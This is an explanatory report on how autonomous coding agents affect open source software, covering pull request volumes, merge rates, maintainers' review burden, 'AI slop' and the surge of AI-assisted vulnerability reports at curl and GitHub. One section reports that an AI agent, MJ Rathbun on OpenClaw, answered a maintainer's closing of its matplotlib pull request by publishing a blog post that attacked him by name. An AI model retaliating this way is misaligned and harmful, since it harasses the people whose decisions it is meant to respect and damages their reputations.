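# How autonomous coding agents affect the open source software ecosystem

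## Open source software, its maintainers and coding agents

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its code. The Linux operating system and the Apache web server are famous examples, but small components that programmers build into other software are far more common. Each does one job, such as reading dates or compressing images. Companies pay some of the people who maintain open source code, and many others do it unpaid. Coding agents are AI systems that plan programming tasks and carry them out using tools, with little or no human action between steps. They now use open source code and send very large numbers of changes to it. Their effect on open source depends on which stage of a project they are involved in.

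### From a repository to other people's programs

Suppose a programmer writes a small piece of JavaScript that converts dates between formats. She keeps it in a repository, a set of files with a record of every change to them, and hosts the repository on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. Each recorded change is a commit, and sending commits to the site is a push. One file holds the licence. Under the permissive Berkeley (BSD) licence, anyone can modify the code and sell the result without releasing their own source. The General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source on the same terms.

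An open source project's maintainer reviews changes to the code, decides which to accept and publishes releases. Other people can open an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request on the project's page, or a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The maintainer reads the change, runs the tests, may ask for corrections, and then either merges (accepts) the pull request or closes it. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged. Anyone who dislikes the maintainer's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately as a fork. Forks can split a project's users for years. Several incompatible versions of the email program Sendmail circulated in the 1980s and early 1990s, until its author rewrote it in 1993 and most users dropped the other versions.

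When a version is ready, she publishes it as a package, a unit of reusable software that other programs can install. She uploads it to a registry, a public service that stores and distributes packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A developer of an online shop installs the date package with one command. It is then a dependency of the shop, meaning that the shop needs it to work. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a program that lists twenty packages can end up installing hundreds. The date package therefore runs inside software whose developers have never heard of it, and a bug or security hole in it affects their software too.

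Very few people do most of this work. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) cites a count of 25 million lines of code across 3,149 projects. More than three quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed only once, while the top tenth had written 72% of the code. At Apache, fifteen developers made between 83% and 91% of the changes. These figures are more than twenty years old, but the division between a small core and many one-time contributors still matters for anything that increases the number of one-time contributors.

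### Free code and scarce attention

Economists call the date package a public good because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

Unlike the software, a maintainer's time gets used up. An hour she spends on one pull request can't be spent on another, yet anyone with an account can normally open a pull request. Her attention is like an open-access fishing ground, where each visitor takes a little for free and together they can exhaust it. A thousand more installations of the date package need not take any of her time (the registry pays for the bandwidth), but ten more pull requests may take her an evening. Claims that agents are good or bad for open source often go wrong by combining the effects of more installations and more pull requests.

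GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* uses the maintainers' term "AI slop" for low-quality AI-generated submissions that take more effort to review than they are worth. It reports that in many cases review time has risen faster than the number of maintainers. It compares the volume of contributions to a "denial of service attack on human attention", after the attacks that shut down a website by flooding it with requests. GitHub gives no measurements, but it sells a coding agent, Copilot, and so has little reason to exaggerate the burden that agents create. The article also credits AI with helping newcomers understand unfamiliar code and make a first contribution sooner, and with relieving maintainers of chores such as labelling issues and spotting duplicates.

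### Why anyone maintains a package

If the code is free to all, someone still has to want to write it. Lerner and Tirole treat this as an ordinary choice. A programmer takes part when the net benefit is positive, where

net benefit = (current benefit − current cost) + (delayed benefit − delayed cost).

Programmers who contribute to open source software mainly give up time for other work. The immediate benefits are that they enjoy the work and can use the software themselves. For example, a system administrator who fixes a bug in a tool that her employer runs is also doing her job. The delayed benefits are recognition from peers and better career prospects, through job offers, shares in companies built on the software, or easier access to venture capital. Lerner and Tirole group the desire for recognition and the career motive under the name "signalling incentive", because both depend on showing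 talent to an audience. They expect this incentive to be stronger when the relevant audience can see the work, when effort makes more difference to the result, and when the result reveals more about the programmer's ability.

Some open source developers have benefited from their work through related jobs and businesses. Larry Wall, who created the programming language Perl, took a job with a publisher of manuals for open source programs. Eric Allman, who wrote Sendmail, founded a company that sold services and easier-to-use add-ons while keeping the core program open. The company employed two engineers who worked almost full time on the open version. The date package's author might hope for smaller returns, such as a better job, some consulting, or a paid edition with extra features.

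Lerner and Tirole base all this on four case studies and a set of interviews, and they present it as exploratory. They also suspect that founders such as Wall and Allman began mainly because they had a problem to fix, and that the private rewards of leadership grew later. The career motive seems to be one strong reason among several, and it is probably stronger for people who join an established project than for those who start one.

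Coding agents cut the work of preparing a pull request to almost nothing, but the maintainer still has to read it. A merged change is also weaker evidence of talent when an agent may have written it, though a student can still gain from a longer list of contributions until employers discount them. Maintainers may also have a smaller audience, since a company can have its agent install a package without ever learning who wrote it. A maintainer who wrote a package for her own job still has the same reason to keep it working, because that reason doesn't depend on an audience.

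### What an agent does with a package

A person typically starts a coding agent with an instruction in plain language. The agent reads the relevant files, plans the work, edits code, runs the tests, fixes what fails and returns a result. On GitHub, that result is often a draft pull request for a person to review.

An agent building the online shop is a user of the date package. It works out that the shop needs date conversion, chooses this package over the alternatives and runs the install command. In vibe coding, where a person builds software by instructing an AI that selects and assembles the code, that person often reads neither the code nor its documentation, and so may never see the package's name. The agent could also copy the few functions it needs, or write its own versions, so that the shop doesn't depend on the package.

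Other tasks affect the maintainer. If the conversion fails on 29 February, the agent can file an issue, or write a fix and open a pull request. Someone else can ask an agent to look for security holes in the date package. With the right npm credentials, an agent can also publish a new release of the package or a new package that competes with it.

Automated contributions predate coding agents. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, opened 40.15 million pull requests in 2025, and projects merged 14.17 million, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). Dependabot follows a fixed routine, and a maintainer can tell at a glance what its pull requests are for. But a coding agent's pull request can change any part of the code for any reason, so a maintainer has to review it much like one from a stranger.

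### How much of the activity on GitHub comes from agents

The largest counts come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on activity on the site, published on 28 October 2026. In the year to 30 September 2026, people and agents pushed code to the site 17.9 billion times and made 34.3 billion commits, and projects merged 1.3 billion pull requests (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's*, 2026). *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same figure for pushes, which exceeds the total for 2024 and 2025 combined. Agents started more than 40% of September's pull requests, about 110 million, up from 17% in March. GitHub linked the rise to better models, wider use of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, but did not say how much each contributed. The traffic also strained GitHub's own machines, and *GitHub says commits have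 doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) traces an outage to a shortage of capacity.

The 40% covers only pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect, as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. It is therefore a minimum, and it is a share of pull requests rather than of code. About 87% of the agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

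The 110 million agent-started pull requests in September were about six times the March figure, which puts March at about 18 million out of roughly 108 million pull requests in all. September's total would then have been at most 275 million. These estimates rest on round numbers, but they suggest that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million to perhaps 165 million. Either people opened more pull requests too, or many agents went undetected.

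For open source, the main difficulty is that these totals generally include private repositories, as EconoTimes notes. Private repositories received 81.5% of all contributions on GitHub in the year to August 2025, where contributions include pushes, comments, reviews, issues and pull requests. If pull requests divide in about the same way, agents could have started 40% of them overall by starting 49% of those in private repositories and none in public ones. The public share could also be far above 40%. We can conclude from the headline figure that agents have become a normal way to write software, but not how many pull requests they send to open source maintainers.

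Comparing editions of the report is risky for a related reason. The 2025 edition covers only public activity, unless it notes otherwise, and reports nearly one billion commits. Comparing that with the 2026 edition's 34.3 billion would suggest growth of about 35 times. But the 2026 edition's figure for the previous year, which Rojas quotes, is 12.9 billion, which gives growth of about 2.7 times.

Public activity grew quickly. Rojas puts public open source contributions at 2.5 billion for the year, more than double the year before. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* found that pushes and pull requests from developers in one economy to public repositories in another rose by 16% in a single quarter. Both figures combine activity by agents and people. A public repository also isn't necessarily open source, since it may have no licence that permits reuse, and many public repositories are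 exercises or personal projects that nobody depends on.

Two studies focus on critical open source projects. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) examined a million repositories that AI World classes as critical, and found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examined a much smaller and more carefully selected group, the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen registries. It searched their commits for explicit markers of AI involvement, such as an agent's account as author or a line crediting an AI tool as co-author, and found them on 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) over the year to 29 July 2026.

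| Source | Population | What it counts | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, from GitHub | All of GitHub, public and private | Pull requests that a detected agent started | 17% (March 2026) | Over 40% (September 2026) |
| AI World | 1 million open source repositories | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | 2% (October 2025) | 10% (May 2026) |
| Nesbitt | 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages | Commits with an explicit AI marker | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July 2026) |

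The share of commits with markers depends heavily on which projects are sampled. The analyst Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk had found markers on fewer than 1% of commits in fifteen large projects, many of them written in C, during the first half of 2026. Nesbitt found them on 4.13% of commits in his sample for the same six months. He tested the reasons for the gap and found that the different sample explained about three percentage points and his wider set of markers about half a point. Within his sample, ten repositories supplied 40.8% of the marked commits, and most active repositories had none.

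Nesbitt's figures are also a minimum, because people can use AI without leaving a marker, and many probably do. GitHub reported in 2025 that half of open source projects had at least one maintainer who used Copilot, whereas Nesbitt found a marker in only 15.4% of the repositories that were active in July 2026. A more important limitation for maintainers is that his method counts only commits that reached a project's main line of code. It leaves out pull requests that maintainers review and then close, so a project's maintainers could spend most of their reviewing time on agents' work while its measured share stayed close to zero.

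## Pull requests and issues: cheap to submit, costly to review

Before coding agents, anyone who wanted to change an open source project had to learn enough about its code to write something plausible, which could take an evening or several weekends. That effort kept many weak submissions from reaching maintainers. It was also a sign of commitment. People who had spent that long on a project might come back, so teaching them could be worth a maintainer's time. Agents remove most of that effort, but a maintainer still has to check that a change works, fits the design and is covered by tests, and that someone will be able to maintain it later.

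### The cost of an accepted change

Suppose a review takes c hours on average, and maintainers merge a share p of the pull requests they review. Reviewing N pull requests takes N × c hours and yields N × p accepted changes, so

review hours per accepted change = c / p.

Pull requests that maintainers can't get to wait in a queue:

weekly backlog growth = submissions per week − reviews that maintainers can complete per week.

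Suppose a project receives 40 pull requests a week and its maintainers have 20 hours a week for reviewing. If each review takes c = 0.5 hours, they can review all 40. If they merge 50%, they accept 20 changes a week and spend 1 hour of reviewing per accepted change. Now suppose agents raise submissions to 120 a week and the merge rate falls to 20%. Each accepted change then takes 2.5 hours of reviewing, and the backlog grows by 80 pull requests a week. The 120 submissions contain 24 good changes, up from 20. But maintainers who review in order of arrival will accept only about 8 a week, down from 20, because they spend most of their time on changes they reject.

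The example assumes that rejecting a change takes as long as accepting one, which is often too pessimistic. If an accepted change takes a hours to review and a rejected one takes r hours, the total review time per accepted change is a + r(1 − p)/p. With a at half an hour and r at three minutes, the same fall in the merge rate raises this time only from 0.55 to 0.7 hours. The burden on maintainers therefore depends heavily on how quickly they can recognise a bad submission. A plausible change that takes half an hour to find fault with takes much more of their time than obvious nonsense. Real queues also don't grow forever, because maintainers close old pull requests unread and some submitters give up.

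The main studies so far measure submissions and merge rates. None of them timed reviewers, so c is still a guess.

### More pull requests and lower merge rates in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest test of whether this is happening. The researchers first collected complaints by maintainers and mentors of new contributors from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list. The complaints were concentrated in 2025. The researchers used them to predict that the number of pull requests and issues would rise and that a smaller share of each would reach a successful end.

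They tested the predictions on 294 GitHub repositories. Each had at least 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), received at least 100 contributions a year, and was listed in a directory of projects that offer tasks for beginners. The data cover 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from January 2023 to December 2025.

The analysis uses a Bayesian structural time-series model. For each measure, the model estimates the usual weekly level and variation from 2023 and 2024 data, then projects them into 2025 to estimate what would have happened without the change under study. The estimated effect is the difference between this counterfactual and what actually happened.

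| Measure, compared with the counterfactual for 2025 | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +6.80% (520 more) | +6.91% (497 more) | +5.84% (25 more) |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues per week | −8.12% (431 fewer) | −12.40% (453 fewer) | +4.00% (58 more, not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

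The largest change is in the merge rate of one-time contributors, who have submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a given project. Their merge rate was 18.18% below the counterfactual in relative terms, or about nine percentage points, which implies a drop from roughly 50% to 40%. If the reviewing time per submission stayed the same, each accepted change from a one-time contributor took about 22% more reviewing time.

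But one-time contributors account for very little of the extra volume. Recurring contributors supplied about 497 of the 520 additional pull requests a week. One-time contributors supplied about 25 across all 294 repositories, or one extra pull request per repository every twelve weeks. The full 520 averages fewer than two a week per repository, and the growth was probably very uneven. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 is equal to about a third of the estimated excess, and much of it may have come from Elastic's own developers.

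The overall merge figure is hard to reconcile with the figures for the two groups. One-time contributors sent about 5.5% of pull requests in both the counterfactual and the actual data, so the overall fall should be between 3.45% and 18.18%, but the model's estimate is 1.06%. The model forecasts each series separately, and the results need not agree, so the overall fall is best treated as small and of uncertain size.

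The issue results are weaker still. Issue volume fell, contrary to the prediction, and the issue measures failed a placebo test. Afroz and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had begun in January 2024, when a sound method should find no effect. They found none for pull requests but significant effects for issues, so issue activity was already shifting before 2025. Issue numbers rebounded late in 2025, just as the share of completed issues fell fastest. The researchers suggest that agents able to scan code and write bug reports arrived later than agents able to write changes, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with this data.

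The study also had no control group of projects unaffected by AI, so the estimated effect would include anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's growth. It had no data on who used AI, and it excluded accounts whose names mark them as bots. Some agents, including Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, open pull requests from the account of the person who launched them, but others, such as Devin, use their own accounts (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). The 520 therefore leaves out some of the most visible work by agents. The data also end before the 2026 surge in agent-started pull requests.

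In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no broad fall in merge rates in projects whose own developers had adopted AI assistants. They identified these projects by the chat logs developers had saved in them, and compared activity before and after the first chat. The two findings can both be right. AI use was heaviest in small projects with little collaboration, and 1,240 repositories had only 9,510 pull requests between them, fewer than eight each on average. Most of these developers were probably using AI on code they already knew, with few submissions from strangers to review.

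### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had openly called slop by renaming or labelling them. The researchers searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". They found 1,959 matches up to the end of July 2026 and removed 173 false positives by hand, which left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

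The first flagged pull request dates from July 2024. There were at most a handful a month until the summer of 2025, then 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026. June and July had 327 and 335. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291. Together they account for 42% of the total. The median affected repository had four or five. Most of the 1,074 authors had a single flagged pull request, though one had 52.

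These pull requests are mostly small. The median one has a single commit, touches two files and adds or deletes 37 lines in total. Raskin and colleagues compared them with 166,884 pull requests from a study published in 2014, well before coding agents, and found the same medians for commits and files. A maintainer therefore can't filter out slop by size. Projects merged 85% of the older pull requests but only 0.6% of the flagged ones. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours, but that includes time when nobody was looking at them, so it can't be used to estimate c.

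Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The rest were not necessarily hiding AI use, since maintainers may have mistaken some beginners' work for an AI's. However, only 4.1% of authors protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their pull request.

The researchers also read the discussions and classified the reasons that maintainers gave. One pull request could have several.

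| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 |
| Change had no value for the project | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
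| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Fix didn't solve the problem | 64 |
| Code failed to build | 42 |

A program can easily detect some of these, such as code that fails to build or a description that leaves out a required section, and bots caught another 79 breaches of contribution rules. But only someone who knows the project can tell that a change is pointless or that a fix addresses the wrong problem, and reviewers spend their time on these cases. More than three quarters of the cases without a stated reason came from Transformers and Click. Maintainers there may have been too tired to explain, as the researchers suggest, or may have had a policy of not replying.

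A pull request enters the data only if a maintainer disliked it, suspected AI, and said so in one of a few particular words. That selection guarantees a very low merge rate, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often agents' pull requests are merged in general. The count of flagged cases is also a minimum, because it leaves out projects that close slop silently or use another label, and people often delete rejected pull requests (seven disappeared during the study). For the same reason, the finding that 99% of these repositories had no flagged cases is weak evidence that they had no problem. The growth in flagged cases could also partly reflect the spread of the word "slop" among maintainers.

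### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Most research on pull requests openly made by agents uses AIDev, a public dataset. The release described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars. Projects had merged 71.5% of those, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a merge rate of 67.6% for a version of AIDev with 71,677 pull requests up to October 2025.

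| Agent | Merge rate, data to July 2025 | Merge rate, data to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| Google Jules | not included | 58.1% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 52.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 50.8% |
| All agents | 71.5% | 67.6% |

The overall merge rate fell only because Codex, which had by far the highest rate, supplied a smaller share of the pull requests, down from 65% in the earlier data to 50% in the later data. Codex's own merge rate rose slightly, and the combined rate for the other agents rose from about 51% to 53%, so the overall fall doesn't show that projects became less willing to merge agents' work. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal elsewhere in the data. Pull requests with a line crediting a co-author had a merge rate 21.8 percentage points lower than the rest, but excluding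 Codex's pull requests, the rate was 23.7 points higher for those with the line.

The merge rates in this table aren't a fair way to rank the agents, because people use them in different projects and for different work. Across agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements. The rates also count open pull requests as unmerged, which lowers Copilot's rate in particular. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that an unusually large share of Copilot's pull requests were still open.

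More popular projects seem to merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked only at repositories with at least 500 stars, which had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%. In the wider group of repositories with more than 100 stars, the figure is about 77%.

A larger problem for measuring maintainers' workload is that the person who launched the agent often merges its pull request without involving another maintainer. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. In Russo's data, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Much of AIDev therefore records developers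 using agents on their own projects, where nobody has to review a stranger's code.

More recent data support the same point. The developers studied in Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used Claude Code in mid-2026 and had more than 90% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Hua also tested whether a stronger model helps, using a 19-day period when a US export order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 297 of its users had to fall back on weaker models. The estimated effect of having Fable 5 was a 1.4 percentage point increase in their merge rate, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Because merge rates were already so high and developers were merging their own work, this result provides little evidence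 about whether better models will make submissions to other people's projects more acceptable.

Comparisons with people working on the same projects are more useful. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two. In one, popular repositories accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In the other, projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than pull requests the same developers wrote without it. The second comparison rules out the explanation that people who use agents are worse programmers, though they may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. Russo found that, across 280 repositories, the time taken to resolve a pull request varied 1.76 times as much between projects for agents' pull requests as for people's.

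Even a careful merge doesn't guarantee that a change does what its description claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster and re-ran some of them. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Only 6 of 23 rejected fixes delivered what they claimed, so maintainers may have filtered out some of the bad ones, although the two groups faced different tests. To check such a claim properly, a maintainer has to run the old and new code repeatedly under controlled conditions, which can take far longer than reading a short change. Many seem to use the agent's track record in the repository as a shortcut, since acceptance rose with that record from roughly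 a third to 70%.

### Why people submit changes nobody asked for

Submitting a pull request is worthwhile for a contributor when p × B is greater than e, where p is the chance that it gets merged, B is what the merge is worth to them, and e is the effort of preparing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contributor values a merge as much as two hours of their time and has a one in ten chance of getting it. The expected value is twelve minutes, so they would spend five minutes prompting an agent but wouldn't spend ten hours preparing the change. They don't take into account the half hour the maintainer spends reviewing it.

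Contributors' motives are less certain. The maintainers quoted by Afroz and colleagues mostly blamed the job market. GitHub profiles display a calendar of each user's activity, and job applicants can point to merged changes in well-known projects. One Reddit user described an incentive to "farm GitHub contributions for resumes". This is Lerner and Tirole's signalling incentive, except that the signal now takes almost no effort to produce. Some contributors want bounties, which are payments for fixing a bug or reporting a security hole. One maintainer warned that others may be building up respectable-looking accounts so that they can later slip malicious code into widely used software.

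These are mostly maintainers' opinions about submitters' motives, and none of these studies surveyed the submitters. Raskin and colleagues add two more motives, curiosity about what an agent can do and a sincere but misguided wish to help. In 13 of their cases, maintainers objected that the submitter was using the project for private ends, such as trying out an AI tool or advertising a service. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests referred to an existing issue, so many submitters, or their agents, were at least working from the project's own list of problems. This creates a different problem when the issue was meant for someone else. Mentors on the mailing list complained that contributors were taking all the simplest "good first issues", which projects set aside for beginners.

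### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a dispute over one of these beginner tasks at matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, became widely known. An account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance improvement for an issue labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a newly released program for operating autonomous agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request and referred to the agent's website in his explanation, according to Mossdorf in *WTF*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

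Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The maintainer gives another reason, specific to this issue, in a follow-up post (Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). He had found the possible improvement himself and left it for a beginner to learn from, though he spent longer writing it up and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone.

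It isn't clear how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh thought a person might have told it to write the post or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. The attack could also have resulted from the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality, which the agent can edit. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had left it running for six days after the attack.

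Shambaugh spent days dealing with the consequences of a minor review. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written, then withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up. This is a single case, and few rejected pull requests lead to anything like it. But it shows that rejecting a pull request can have consequences that c does not include, and that an agent can cause them with as little effort as it takes to submit code.

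The incident also shows a benefit that the formula c / p leaves out by counting every rejected pull request as a pure loss. When a beginner sends a flawed change, the reviewer can see from the mistakes what the beginner has misunderstood and explain it, and some of those beginners return as regular contributors. Mentors told the mailing list that they used to enjoy this work. With AI-written code, they can no longer see what the submitter understood, and one felt that reviewing had become free work for robots.

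## Vulnerability reports and the work of fixing what agents find

Ignoring a vulnerability report is much riskier than closing a pull request unread, which at worst loses the maintainer a useful change. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something they shouldn't, such as read other people's data. If the report is true, everyone who runs the software stays exposed until someone fixes it. Reporters normally send these reports privately so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a fix exists. As a result, only a few trusted people can help with the work, and reporters can't see that someone else has already found the same flaw.

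Some projects also pay bug bounties for valid reports. As with pull requests, anyone who can prepare submissions with little effort gains by sending many, even if few succeed.

### From a report to an installed fix

The best-documented case is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and blogs about its security reports. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), each report requires him to check the claim, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out which version introduced the flaw, and write a public advisory that explains it to users. He also discusses all this with the reporter and the rest of the security team. A confirmed vulnerability gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.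 Users are safe only once they install a release with the fix.

| Step | Main work | Effect of agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Search the code for mistakes | Much cheaper |
| Reproduce it | Write a small program that triggers it | Much cheaper |
| Assess it | Decide whether it is a vulnerability, and how severe | Little saving, since agents often misjudge this |
| Fix it | Write and test a patch | Some saving, but maintainers usually rework the patch |
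| Write the advisory | Trace the affected versions and explain the risk | Some help with research |
| Release and install | Publish a new version and get users to update | Little change |

Agents save time mostly for the reporter. Writing a reproducer used to be a hard part of a reporter's job, but it now takes "just a prompt or two", as Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. According to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), assessing each issue still takes hours to days, and longer for better reports, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. This is one maintainer's estimate, but it suggests that the review cost c from the previous section is far higher for vulnerability reports than for most pull requests.

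### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

Curl's bug bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains that rewards depended on the severity of the flaw. For years, about one report in six described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell to one in twenty or thirty, so the team had to assess three to five times as many reports for each real flaw.

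Many of the false reports described invented bugs in detail. Stenberg's slides describe one that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. Someone who knew the code had to check it, because a polished report might have been true.

Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in January 2026. The project also left HackerOne, which had handled its reports, and began taking them through GitHub. That didn't work well, and *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

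### Better reports, and more of them

The false reports then almost stopped. By 22 April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and many more of the rest described ordinary bugs. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate in earlier years.

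Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't be the whole explanation. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Django, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, but better models would explain a change across so many projects more easily than one project's decision would.

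The new reports created more work than the false ones had. With twice as many reports and 15–16% of them confirmed instead of 3–5%, curl would have had roughly six to nine times as many real vulnerabilities to fix as in 2025. By November 2026, its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Not all of them came from outsiders, because the project also runs AI scanners on its own code. Several such tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May.

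In late May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving more than once a day and taking up almost all his working time. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his colleagues. He wrote that they could have ignored the reports but felt obliged to fix flaws in software they had shipped.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July, except from customers with paid support contracts. They went back to reviewing pull requests and improving documentation, which the reports had crowded out. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and several other projects took a similar break. Curl's team expected a surge of reports when it reopened on 3 August but received seven in the first week, with one confirmed vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, August 2026). That was close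 to the normal rate before the pause, so most of the reports people would have sent in July hadn't piled up. Some reporters may have lost interest or moved on to other projects.

The relief didn't last. In October the maintainers released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and since 26 October they have asked reporters to file minor ones, those below the two highest severity levels, publicly as ordinary GitHub issues. Over 90% of recent submissions are minor by this definition. Stenberg accepts that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but he hopes more people will help assess reports and check fixes. The project can't dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because someone else could then register them through the CVE programme's appeals process.

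Curl may have received better reports than most projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects had the worst slop and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. A project can also receive accurate security reports and poor pull requests at the same time.

### The advisory surge of May 2026

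GitHub's figures show growth well beyond a few famous projects. Its Advisory Database collects advisories for open source packages, and its staff review some of them by hand. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports 1,560 reviewed advisories for May 2026, more than five times a typical month. In 2025, staff reviewed 3,734 newly reported advisories, or about 311 a month, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.

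Incoming reports grew at a similar rate. Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Maintainers' own advisories rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000. GitHub, which can assign CVE numbers, received almost 4,000 requests for them in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier.

Vulnerability reports quadrupled in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli, quoted in Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people reporting more than doubled, and none of them sent more than about 3% of the total, so a few prolific submitters don't explain the rise. Some of the growth may have come from more projects switching on private reporting, which over 1.7 million repositories now use.

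The quality of reports seems to have held up, at least among those that lead to a request for a CVE number. GitHub continued to grant 91–94% of these requests, in line with or above past rates. But that figure excludes private reports that maintainers reject before anyone requests a number, which are the most likely to be slop.

GitHub's reviewers couldn't keep up. From mid-April, reviews took about a week, then several weeks for many advisories. A complete advisory takes a few minutes to check, but when one leaves out the affected versions, reviewers have to reconstruct them from the project's history. When it gives only a common package name, they have to work out which registry the package is in. GitHub has given them AI tools for this research, though people still make every decision.

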